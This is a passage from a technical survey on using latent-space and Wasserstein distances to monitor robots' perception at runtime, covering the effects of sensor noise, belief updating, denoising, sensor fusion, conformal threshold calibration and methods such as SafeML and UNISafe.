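It is 1 if the noise has no effect on the encoder's output, and 0 if the output changes as much when only the noise changes as when everything does.

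Some metric methods performed well. SimSR did best on most tasks with direct measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC consistently came last, and the two baselines were stronger than earlier papers had suggested. For SAC and DeepMDP, the greyscale videos were barely harder than a plain background, so a good score there is little evidence of filtering. The hardest condition with images was independent random noise on every background pixel.

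Much of the difference between methods came from layer normalization, which is unrelated to behavioural distances. It rescales each latent vector to a standard mean and spread. The table shows its effect on average reward (maximum 1,000) for two tasks with noisy measurements.

| Method | Four-legged running, without | with | Turning a spinner (hard), without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 381 | 891 | 168 | 926 |
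| SimSR | 847 | 833 | 885 | 917 |
| DBC | 220 | 291 | 98 | 96 |
| MICo | 418 | 467 | 207 | 335 |

SimSR gains little from layer normalization because it already has its own normalization. With layer normalization, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR. Removing SimSR's loss for predicting the next latent state sharply reduced its performance.

In the clearest test of the metric loss, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent collect the data and trained a separate encoder on them, so that no other objective could affect the result. Encoders trained only on a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next latent state. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally brought no further improvement.

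These results contradict the original papers' explanation more than the theory of the metric. The exact bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The policy-dependent version loses this property if the policy reacts to the noise. The learned versions add further errors because they estimate a distance for the current policy from data recorded under older policies, and because they rely on an imperfect transition model. Prediction in latent space, which DeepMDP introduced for its value bound, is simpler and better supported.

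The study does not compare latent distances with differences in the measured frequency of failure, which would be a direct and important test for safety monitoring. Its denoising factor shows whether irrelevant changes produce small distances, but it is an average and ignores scale. An encoder could score close to 1 and still place the wet floor next to the dry one, as long as such pairs are rare. The study also assumes that each observation determines the underlying state, which excludes cases where the robot has to maintain a belief about it.

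### Hazards that do not affect the reward

Suppose the robot now receives a reward of 1 per step, whether it is upright or lying on the floor. Because all rewards are equal, the bisimulation distance between any two of the three states is zero, even though the robot still falls five times as often on the wet floor. An encoder trained perfectly on this metric would merge all three states, discarding the difference in fall risk just as it discards the poster on the wall. Better training would therefore remove information about the hazard more completely.

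Prediction losses do not reliably stop an encoder from merging the three states. An encoder that merges them predicts its own next latent state without error, so both of DeepMDP's losses are also zero. An image reconstruction loss might preserve the difference between the states, but only to the extent that the difference shows up in the pixels.

The direct remedy is to add a safety cost $C(s,a)$ with a weight $\lambda$:

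$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big(|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\lambda\,|C(s_1,a)-C(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_1^d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big)$$

If each step spent lying on the floor has a cost of 1 and $\lambda=1$, all the distances in the example return to their earlier values, including 3.45 between dry and wet. The wet floor does not need its own label, because the transport term propagates the cost of a fall back to the states that lead to it. With a weight of $\lambda=0.01$, however, the distance between dry and wet is only 0.03, and in a task with large rewards an encoder of limited size could ignore it with almost no increase in its loss.

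## What does noise in the observations do to the distance?

An encoder that arranges situations by their consequences still depends on its sensor readings. Noise in those readings can increase the distance from the safe reference when the robot is safe, or decrease it when the robot is in danger.

### False alarms

In the earlier example with a distance of 0.5, suppose the mean returns to 0 and only the wider spread remains, with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Then

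$$W_2=\sqrt{(0-0)^2+(0.9-0.5)^2}=0.4$$

which is still 80% of the original distance. If these are beliefs, fog on the lens alone can set off an alarm while the robot is on its usual path. The alarm would still have some justification, because the wider belief gives 4.8% probability to states beyond the hazard at 1.5, compared with 0.13% for the reference.

Encoders that output a single latent state have a similar problem. The program treats each noisy state as exact, so the states it records over time are more spread out. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 raises their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.9. We can bound the effect on $W_2$ with a coupling that pairs each clean state with its noisy version. The average squared distance within the pairs is the variance of the noise, so noise with standard deviation $s$ on one coordinate can raise $W_2$ by at most $s$. This bound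 grows with the number of coordinates. Noise of 0.1 on each of the simulated car's 544 latent coordinates gives a bound of 0.1 × √544, or about 2.3.

### Hidden danger

A belief combines the latest reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, and Bayes' rule gives a reading less weight the noisier it is. Suppose the prediction, or prior, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor returns the true position $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $R$. After a reading $y$, the posterior density is proportional to

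$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[x^2+\frac{(y-x)^2}{R}\right]\right)$$

Collecting the terms in $x$ gives another Gaussian, with mean $y/(1+R)$ and variance $R/(1+R)$. Its distance from the prior is therefore

$$W_2=\sqrt{\left(\frac{y}{1+R}\right)^2+\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{R}{1+R}}\right)^2}$$

Now let the hazard begin at 3, and let the robot be at 4, where the sensor also places it.

| Noise variance $R$ | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | $W_2$ from the prior | Believed probability beyond 3 | Typical $W_2$ in safe operation |
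|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 3.25 | 67% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 0.995 | 0.04 | 0.15% | 0.10 |

The robot is equally deep in the hazard in all three rows. The calculation in the last row is correct, since a reading of 4 from a sensor with a typical error of about 10 provides very little information. But if the prior resembles the safe reference, the monitor shows almost no distance, so a failing sensor looks like safe operation.

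The last column gives the root-mean-square distance when the robot's position follows the prior. With a working sensor, the distance is about 1, because each reading moves and narrows the belief. As the sensor fails, the distance falls toward zero. A monitor that raises an alarm only above a threshold would therefore raise fewer alarms as the sensor got worse.

The motion model partly determines which of the two errors occurs. Without useful readings, a world model trained mostly on safe runs may predict that the robot is somewhere in its usual range, and the belief then settles on the reference. If the model instead adds 0.1 to the variance at every step, then after 30 steps without useful readings the belief has a standard deviation of 2 and is at a $W_2$ distance of 1 from its initial prior, so it may eventually set off an alarm.

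The program also needs the right value of $R$. If it uses 0.25 when the true value is 99, it gives heavy weight to nearly worthless readings. The posterior means of a safe robot then scatter with a standard deviation of 8, and false alarms are constant. If it uses 99 for a sensor with a true noise variance of 0.25, it gives almost no weight to an accurate reading of 4.

### What to report besides the distance

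A monitor can separate most of these cases by reporting a few more numbers, such as how much of the distance comes from the mean and how much from the spread. In the false alarm, the mean contributed 0 and the spread 0.4. For the good sensor in the table, the mean contributed 3.2 and the spread 0.55.

The reading removed a share $1/(1+R)$ of the prior variance, which is 80%, 20% and 1% in the three rows. A small distance is evidence of safety only if recent readings have removed a substantial share of the variance. When they have removed 1%, the monitor should report that it has no evidence either way.

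The third number is how far the reading fell from its predicted value, in units of the standard deviation $\sqrt{1+R}$ that the program expected. For the reading of 4, this is 3.6, 1.8 and 0.4. This number is better than the distance for detecting a wrong noise model. With an assumed $R$ of 0.25 and a true one of 99, readings typically differ from their predicted values by about nine expected standard deviations, in both directions. If the robot has really moved, the errors tend to be on one side.

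All this requires an internal state that represents uncertainty. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* notes that most reinforcement learning systems use sequence models with no internal mechanism for this, and adds a network layer that performs the Gaussian update above.

### Learning the belief update

The exact update was easy because the prior and the noise were both known. In a learned latent space, a program has to learn them. Avalos and colleagues propose the Wasserstein Belief Updater (WBU), an algorithm that alternates between training a latent model of the environment, a network that updates the belief, and a policy.

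The latent model pairs each true state $s$ with the observation $o$ it produced and treats the pair as one larger state. The sensor's randomness then becomes part of the transition between pairs, and the observation can be read directly from the pair. This lets a Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, the discrete latent model described earlier, learn the dynamics and the sensor together. One part of its decoder reconstructs the true state, and the other reconstructs the observation.

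The latent model and the decoded observations together form a latent POMDP with its own exact belief update. Avalos and colleagues place a Gaussian with a learned variance around each decoded observation. Without the Gaussian, the update would assign zero probability to every latent state whose decoded observation differed even slightly from the real one, and training would have no gradient.

Avalos and colleagues argue that the true states are often available during training, since a simulator holds them in memory and a laboratory robot can carry extra sensors. However, the model learns the noise present in training, so the learned observation function is wrong if a camera later becomes dirtier than any in the training data.

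The exact update still takes too much computation, because it sums over all latent states. In the experiments, each state consisted of 5 to 20 binary variables, and 20 binary variables have about a million combinations. A neural network therefore approximates the update. It takes the current vector of belief parameters, the last action and the new observation, and returns the next vector. A normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, turns the vector into a belief that can have several peaks. The policy receives the same vector, but training the policy cannot change the belief network.

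Let $b^*_h$ be the exact latent belief after a history $h$ of actions and observations, and $\hat b_h$ the network's belief. The belief loss is their average Wasserstein distance over the histories that the policy produces:

$$L_B=\mathbb{E}_h\,W_1(b^*_h,\hat b_h)$$

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns the quality of the model. Let $V(h)$ be the expected future reward after history $h$ in the real environment and $\bar V(h)$ the same quantity in the latent POMDP. With $\bar R$ for the largest latent reward and $K_V=\bar R/(1-\gamma)$,

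$$\mathbb{E}_h\,|V(h)-\bar V(h)|\le\frac{L_R+G_R+\bar R L_B+\gamma K_V\,(L_P+G_P+L_B+L_O)}{1-\gamma}$$

$L_R$ and $L_P$ are the reward and transition losses from DeepMDP. $L_O$ is the total variation distance between the real observations and those of the latent model. $G_R$ and $G_P$ measure the effect of not seeing the state. $G_R$ is the average difference between the predicted reward in the true latent state and in a state drawn from the belief, and $G_P$ is the corresponding distance between the predicted next states.

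Noise can keep $G_R$ and $G_P$ above zero even when the program has learned everything perfectly, so the guarantee is loosest where observations are most ambiguous. When the robot gives 75% probability to an open door after one noisy reading, the true state and a state drawn from this belief disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If an open door is worth a reward of 1 and a closed one 0, and every belief is this uncertain, $G_R$ is 0.375. With $\gamma=0.9$, this adds 3.75 to the bound, on a scale of values that runs to 10, even though a perfect model with exact beliefs would make no error.

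The second theorem concerns the quality of the representation, which matters more for a monitor. It assumes that the variance of the latent observation function goes to zero. For the optimal policy of the latent POMDP and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a constant $K$ such that two histories satisfy

$$|V(h_1)-V(h_2)|\le K\,W_1(\hat b_1,\hat b_2)+\varepsilon+E\left(\frac{1}{H(h_1)}+\frac{1}{H(h_2)}\right)$$

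where

$$E=\frac{L_R+G_R+(K+\gamma K_V+\bar R)\,L_B+\gamma K_V\,(L_P+G_P+L_O)}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term means that histories leading to nearby beliefs have similar values. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, but the theorem does not give the size of $K$ that this requires. $E$ contains the same errors as in the first theorem, but $L_B$ is also weighted by $K$ because the network's beliefs replace the exact ones.

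The theorem's bound contains the factor $1/H(h)$, where $H(h)$ is the frequency of history $h$ under the policy. This factor weakens the theorem considerably. If each step gives one of two equally likely readings, any particular 20-step history has a probability of less than one in a million. The factor then exceeds a million, and even a tiny $E$ makes the bound useless. DeepMDP's average-case theorem has the same problem with rare states, but single histories are far rarer than single states.

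### Training with KL

Despite the algorithm's name, the belief network trains on the KL divergence from its belief to the exact one, never on a Wasserstein distance. This KL divergence needs samples only from the network. Estimating a Wasserstein distance in its dual form would also need samples from the exact update, which are hard to obtain. It would require training a second network against the first, which is unstable, and limiting the second network's steepness.

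This choice weakens the guarantee. Avalos and colleagues note that the KL divergence gives a guarantee only as the divergence approaches zero. In the limit where the latent states become discrete, Pinsker's inequality gives $W_1\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ for the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, provided no two latent states are more than 1 apart.

$L_B$ appears twice in the first theorem, with a total coefficient of $\bar R/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1. Values can then reach 100, and keeping the belief's contribution below 1 requires $L_B$ to be below 0.0001. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only when the KL divergence is below 0.00000002 nats.

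The training loss also measures the error in one update at a time, starting from the network's own current belief, while $L_B$ compares beliefs after whole histories. Small errors in single updates can therefore accumulate without appearing in the training loss.

The direction of the divergence matters for safety too. Suppose the exact belief gives a hazard 1% probability, and the network gives it zero and rescales the rest. The KL divergence that the program minimizes is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Training therefore penalizes the network only slightly for dropping an unlikely but dangerous state from its belief.

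### Noisy cart-pole and Space Invaders

Avalos and colleagues compared WBU with two algorithms that use recurrent networks, which compress the history into a vector. R-A2C trains such a network together with the policy. Deep variational reinforcement learning (DVRL) adds losses meant to make the network learn a belief, represented by a set of samples and independent Gaussians. Each algorithm had five training runs per environment.

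In the first noisy task, a cart balances a pole, and the program receives positions with Gaussian noise but no velocities. In the second, a simplified version of Space Invaders, a radar-like mask hides each alien with high probability at every step, so the program has to infer the aliens' positions from earlier observations. WBU quickly found better policies than the baselines in both tasks, though R-A2C eventually reached comparable returns with more variance.

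Without the added noise, the results were mixed. When only the velocities were missing from the cart-pole task, R-A2C learned faster, WBU caught up later, and DVRL fell behind. WBU earned the highest rewards in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction and made friendly and enemy fire indistinguishable. It was also the only algorithm that learned to recall the suit of a card shown eight steps earlier.

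The results on these tasks support learning an explicit belief when observations are noisy, but they are weaker evidence about distances. In a two-dimensional picture of the Space Invaders beliefs, neighbouring beliefs had similar values, as the second theorem suggests, but Avalos and colleagues did not test whether the distance between beliefs predicts failure. The noise was part of training, so the experiments do not show how the belief responds to a sensor that suddenly degrades. The observations were small grids and lists of numbers, and the method may require much more computation with camera images.

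### How precise does a belief need to be?

In July 2026, Yoon and Kim's theory of Finite Reliability Representations examined whether it is pointless to distinguish beliefs that a poor sensor's readings can hardly separate, and concluded that this is only partly true.

Yoon and Kim measure how well a sensor can distinguish two beliefs by the total variation distance between the observations that the beliefs predict. Suppose one belief gives the door a 50% chance of being open and another gives 90%. The noisy camera from the earlier example would return "open" with probability 0.40 under the first belief and 0.56 under the second, a difference of 0.16. If a fault replaces half of the readings with coin flips, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.53, and the difference falls to 0.08. They prove that additional independent noise can never increase this distance. Anyone with the original readings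 could add the noise themselves, so the noisier readings cannot support a better test.

This result describes what the next reading can reveal on average. A particular reading can still increase the distance between two beliefs, as in the earlier jump from 0.05 to 2.5.

To find out how much precision a policy needs, Yoon and Kim divide the reachable beliefs into overlapping cells. Within a cell, the long-run value of each action may vary by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy picks one representative belief per cell and takes the action that is best there. At any other belief in the cell, the chosen action may be worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than at the representative, and the best action up to $\varepsilon$ more. Each decision therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$, and the discounted losses add up to at most

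$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The Wasserstein distance provides a way to build the cells. Let $\beta$ be the limit described earlier on how strongly a difference between present beliefs carries over to the next ones, and let $L_r$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. If $\gamma\beta<1$, action values have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_r/(1-\gamma\beta)$, so it is enough that no two beliefs in a cell are farther apart than

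$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma\beta)}{L_r}$$

A small increase in $\beta$ greatly reduces the permitted size. With $\gamma=0.95$, $L_r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the permitted size is 0.0025 for $\beta=1$ and about 0.00065 for $\beta=1.039$. Above $\beta=1.053$ there is no guarantee. Yoon and Kim prove another bound, for a finite number of states, that needs no condition on $\beta$. It uses the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs' probabilities, which is twice their total variation distance.

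Their main numerical example has two hidden states and two actions, and the reward is 1 for the action that matches the state. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, raising the sensor noise from 0.05 to 2.0 increased the number of cells from 21 to 283. The count is small with low noise because the next reading reveals the state almost perfectly, so the present belief affects little beyond the immediate reward. That reward varies from 0 to 1, and steps of 0.05 divide this range into 20 intervals. With a poor sensor, the present belief influences decisions for many steps, so small differences in it have larger consequences. A noisier sensor can thus make it more important to track the belief precisely.

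The policy's actual loss rose from 0.035 to 0.083, still far below the guaranteed limit of 2.0. Noise in carrying out actions instead reduced the number of cells, which fell from 51 to 1 when the robot executed the wrong action 49% of the time, because the choice of command then hardly mattered. One cell is enough for choosing actions in that case, but a safety monitor would still need to distinguish beliefs within it.

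Yoon and Kim also sampled beliefs for a simulated ground vehicle and a two-jointed arm. More sensor noise increased the number of candidate cells for the vehicle, but the share of cells that passed the test did not consistently rise or fall. These tests used an approximate value function from a fully observed version of each task, so they do not certify the unsampled beliefs.

If action values predicted from a learned latent state can be wrong by as much as $\eta$, this method can certify a cell only when $\eta<\varepsilon/2$, however small the cells are. In the example above, $\varepsilon=0.05$, so the error must be below 0.025 when values run up to 20.

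No representation removes the loss that the sensor itself causes. Suppose two states require different actions, a wrong choice costs $\Delta r$, and the average readings in the two states differ by $\Delta h$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a single reading, the expected loss in the worse of the two states is at least

$$\Delta r\left(\frac12-\frac{\Delta h}{2\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)$$

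At least 30% of $\Delta r$ is lost if the noise is as large as the difference between the readings, and at least 45% if it is four times as large. A random guess loses 50%.

### Removing the noise first

A program can also try to recover clean states and measure distances between them, instead of representing uncertainty. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* does this with CaDiff, a method based on a diffusion model. Diffusion models normally add Gaussian noise to clean data in small steps and learn to reverse the process. CaDiff assumes that the robot's observations already contain a few steps' worth of noise, so it removes more steps of noise than it adds. A bisimulation loss then trains the denoised result to predict the same rewards and next states as the observations. The paper calls this result a causal state, meaning one that keeps only what influences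 future rewards and states.

The paper bounds the error in value, but with large constants. Two weights, $C_r$ for rewards and $C_s$ for transitions, must add up to less than 1, and $C_s$ must be at least $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $C_s=0.9$ and $C_r=0.05$, the bound multiplies the $W_1$ error of the transition model by 7,200. If that error is 0.001, the bound allows a value error of up to 7.2 on a scale that runs to 10.

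The experiments used three simulated walking robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant"). Each was tested with velocities missing and with positions missing, making six tasks, all with Gaussian noise on observations and rewards. Across these tasks, CaDiff's returns were at least 14.18% higher than those of soft actor-critic, the algorithm it builds on. They were at least 29.42% higher than those of a method that only removes noise, and at least 136.63% higher than those of DBC, which uses only a bisimulation loss. Each CaDiff update took about 210 milliseconds, compared with 25 for soft actor-critic.

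Denoising did not protect the hopper or the walker from increased noise. When the noise scale rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the best return using only positions stayed at about 790 for the ant, but fell from 214 to 24 for the hopper and from 285 to 34 for the walker.

A denoiser can also hide danger in the same way as the prior. In the Gaussian example, the denoised estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, so a reading of 4 becomes 3.2, 0.8 or 0.04 depending on the noise. A monitor that receives only the denoised estimate can't distinguish 0.04 from an accurate reading near the middle of the robot's usual range, so it should also receive the size of the correction.

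### Combining sensors without a noise model

A robot with several sensors can compare their readings. In *Geometry of Uncertainty*, Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026) train a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the smallest number of actions needed to get from one to the other. One loss keeps successive states at a distance of 1, and another pushes random pairs apart. Further losses make all sensors give the same latent state for the same situation and train a model to predict the next latent state. Training uses only clean data.

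During operation, the program compares each sensor's latent state $z_i$ with the predicted state $\hat z$ and takes a weighted average:

$$z=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\|z_i-\hat z\|+10^{-5}}$$

Suppose the prediction is 0, the camera gives 0.1 and a faulty depth sensor gives 4. A plain average of the two readings would be 2.05, but the weighted average is about 0.20. The weighting doesn't require anyone to specify what kind of noise to expect.

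But the formula depends on the prediction being right. Suppose someone pushes the robot to 4, two working sensors report 4, and a third is stuck at 0.1. The weighted average is about 0.29, because the stuck sensor outweighs the two that work. If all sensors report 4, the average is 4, whether they are correct or share the same fault. With only one sensor, the weight cancels, so the method filters out nothing.

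Reichlin and colleagues tested the MetricMM method on simulated robot arms with a colour camera, a depth camera and a 3D point cloud. The table shows average returns in a task where the arm slides an object to a target while two of the three sensors fail at random.

| Chance of failure per step | MetricMM | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.26 | 7.43 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 4.01 |
| 75% | 4.55 | 0.06 |
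| 90% | 1.33 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.23 | −1.49 |

The returns varied considerably at high failure rates, with a standard deviation of 3.58 for MetricMM in the last row. MetricMM scored between 7.29 and 8.90 when any one sensor failed throughout. The other methods did well only when the point cloud failed, and scored at most 0.28 when either the colour or the depth camera failed, which suggests that they had learned to neglect the point cloud. MetricMM was also the most reliable method when failures lasted 3 or 10 consecutive frames. In a smaller pendulum task, removing either the distance losses or the loss that aligns the sensors eliminated the robustness to noise.

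A latent distance measured in actions would be easier for an engineer to interpret than one in arbitrary units. But Reichlin and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, and performance fell as they made the pendulum's motion more random. Their distance is also the same in both directions, and approximates the number of actions needed in the shorter direction. A robot at the edge of a platform may be one action away from the floor below, so the latent distance is about 1, even if no sequence of actions would bring the robot back up.

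## How does a monitor turn the distance into an alarm?

An engineer first records the reference distribution. While the robot runs, the monitor collects a window of recent latent states, or uses a world model to predict the distribution of the next one. It then computes the distance from the recent or predicted distribution to the reference. If the distance is above a threshold, the monitor hands control to a fallback, such as a slower driving mode or a human operator.

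*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors of this kind from reference images. An engineer supplies a few pictures of a situation, and the monitor measures how far the latent state of the current camera image is from the nearest of them. A logical rule specifies how this distance should change over time. In one example, the rule requires that a robot's gripper never holds an object, so the distance to pictures of an ungrasped object must stay below 0.409. At four successive steps the distance was 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raised the alarm at the fourth, when the gripper had closed on the object. The monitor also computes the remaining margin, which had shrunk from 0.082 to 0.006 by the third step.

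The fallback can itself be dangerous. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that a drone that lands whenever its obstacle detector fails may come down in a tree or on a road. Their controller therefore makes two plans at every step. One continues the task, and the other leads to a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe without its learned perception. For the drone, this could be standing still in an open field. The controller changes the first plan only as much as needed to ensure that the second always exists. The method assumes that some simpler sensor stays accurate when the camera fails.

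Sinha and colleagues also show that a monitor may have little time to raise an alarm. In a simulation, a network trained on images from clear mornings estimated an aircraft's position on a runway. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates got worse immediately, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

### Window length and delay

A longer window gives a more accurate estimate of the current distribution, but it also contains more states from before the fault. Suppose the safe states on one latent coordinate follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. By chance alone, the $W_1$ distance between a window of $n$ independent safe states and the reference averages about $0.64/\sqrt{n}$. If a fault then shifts every new state by $\Delta$ in the same direction, $W_1$ is about $\Delta k/n$ when the window contains $k$ states from after the fault.

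The table puts the threshold at twice the average distance of a safe window and ignores chance variation after the fault.

| Window | Threshold | Steps to detect a shift of 1.0 | Steps to detect a shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 states | 0.26 | 7 | never |
| 100 states | 0.13 | 13 | 65 |
| 400 states | 0.064 | 26 | 129 |

The shortest window is best for a large shift but cannot detect a small one. The longest window detects both, but more slowly than the window of 100, so it would be worth using only for shifts too small for the shorter windows to detect. An engineer who expects both sudden and gradual faults could run two windows at once, although two monitors produce more false alarms than one.

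At ten images per second, 65 steps take 6.5 seconds. Real windows must be longer, because successive images resemble each other and a latent space with many coordinates needs more samples. *Keep your Distance* (2022) uses power analysis to choose the number of samples, calculating how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability.

### Conformal calibration

A rule of thumb is to set the alarm threshold at twice the average safe distance. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from held-out safe runs and limits the rate of false alarms.

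Suppose an engineer has 19 safe runs that played no part in training, and records the largest distance in each. In ascending order, the last four values are 0.58, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.90. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of safe runs, the engineer takes the value at position

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and the brackets mean rounding up. For $\alpha=0.1$, this is position 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is 0.66. If a new safe run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

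This argument assumes only that the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the distance. Consecutive images within a run are not exchangeable, so the example uses one number per run.

A stricter limit on the false-alarm rate requires more calibration runs. The minimum is 19 runs for $\alpha=0.05$, 99 for $\alpha=0.01$, and 999 for $\alpha=0.001$. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.1$, the false-alarm rate of an individual threshold has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

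The calculation also doesn't limit how many dangerous runs the monitor misses. If a random number replaced the distance, it would pass the same calibration and detect nothing. Sinha and colleagues get a guarantee about safety itself, but their calibration needs examples of perception failing in the new conditions. Their guarantee still holds with a poor anomaly score, but the system becomes more cautious.

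### SafeML and SuperStAR

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early family of distance monitors. They compare the data a classifier receives in operation with its training data, using several statistical distances, including the Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The original method does not use the classifier's internal workings and, as *Keep your Distance* notes, gives no systematic way to choose a threshold.

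According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), later versions of SafeML added a bootstrap test for images, measures for time series, and a comparison of the network's internal layers, which comes closest to a latent distance. DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. The threshold is still hard to set, although researchers have proposed automatic methods.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a fallback in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader. A network classifies traffic signs. For each image, the monitor computes the Wasserstein distance between its pixel values and those of the training images in the predicted class, separately for red, green and blue. It then draws random samples from the training data and calculates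 what share of them lie at least as far from the training data as the new image does. If that share is 1% or less for any colour, the monitor marks the classification as unreliable.

The mark feeds into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that also covers speed, spacing and sensor quality. In one case, the mark alone made the fallback state the most probable, at 54%, even though the vehicle's speed and spacing were normal. Without SafeML, the network still rated vehicles as fully safe when they were exceeding the real speed limit after the classifier had misread a sign.

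There is little evidence that the marks are accurate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues analyse two misclassified images in detail, and the monitor flagged both. In their main comparison, it flagged eight of ten scenarios, including two with signs that the classifier had read correctly. They focused on misclassified images, so the results do not show how often the monitor would flag ordinary ones. The rate could be high, because a random sample drawn from many training images resembles the whole set more closely than any one photograph does. Comparing pixel values also ignores their arrangement, so the distance between a sign and a copy with its pixels scrambled would be zero.

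*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) describes SuperStAR, which uses the distance to repair images instead of rejecting them. A reinforcement learning agent uses the Wasserstein distance between the incoming images and a validation set to choose and apply a sequence of transformations, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness. The classifier needs no retraining. In tests with bad weather and corrupted images, the method recovered part of the lost accuracy.

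This avoids a shutdown, but the program cannot restore information that the camera never captured. Like a denoiser, it can also hide danger from a monitor that receives only the corrected images.

### Disagreement between predictions

The monitors above need to observe unusual data before they can react. UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, checks an action before the robot takes it. Five small networks (ten in the simulated car) each predict the next latent state as a Gaussian, and UNISafe measures how much the predictions differ. A large difference is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, so the world model may fail to predict a hazard.

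The measure is the Jensen–Rényi divergence of order 2, which is not a Wasserstein distance. For predictions $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_K$ it is

$$u=H_2\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H_2(\hat f_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

$H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of spread. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. Subtracting the second removes the randomness that the networks predict and leaves their disagreement. The order-2 entropy has a closed form for Gaussians, so the program doesn't need to draw samples.

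For two predictions with means $\Delta$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$u=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}$$

With $\Delta=1$, $u$ is 0.38 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.03 for $\sigma=2$, while $W_2$ is 1 in both cases. The same gap between the means therefore produces a smaller $u$ when the networks predict more noise. $u$ never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however far apart the means are. Small differences also add up across coordinates. If the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 544 coordinates, $u$ is 0.47.

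UNISafe calibrates its threshold on whole runs that the world model did not train on. For each of 30 runs of the tower game Jenga, it found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below, then set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 values. This guarantees that at least 90% of new runs under familiar conditions have at most 10% of their steps above the threshold. A run of 300 steps could contain 30 alarms and still meet this limit. Using each run's maximum instead would rule this out, but UNISafe reports that the resulting threshold is too high to detect many unfamiliar predictions.

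When a proposed action's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, or the action leads to a state from which the robot may be unable to avoid failure, the filter replaces it with a safer one. If the replacement is also too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for help. UNISafe also trains its fallback policy to treat high disagreement as a failure, so the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations.

The simulated car shows how much the threshold matters. Its training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased that figure only to 96% and reduced recognition of safe states to 85%. A density model that scored the predicted latent state without the action recognised 56% of unsafe states. The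 world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations, so a wrong prediction may seem normal.

In a second simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
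| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of the predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

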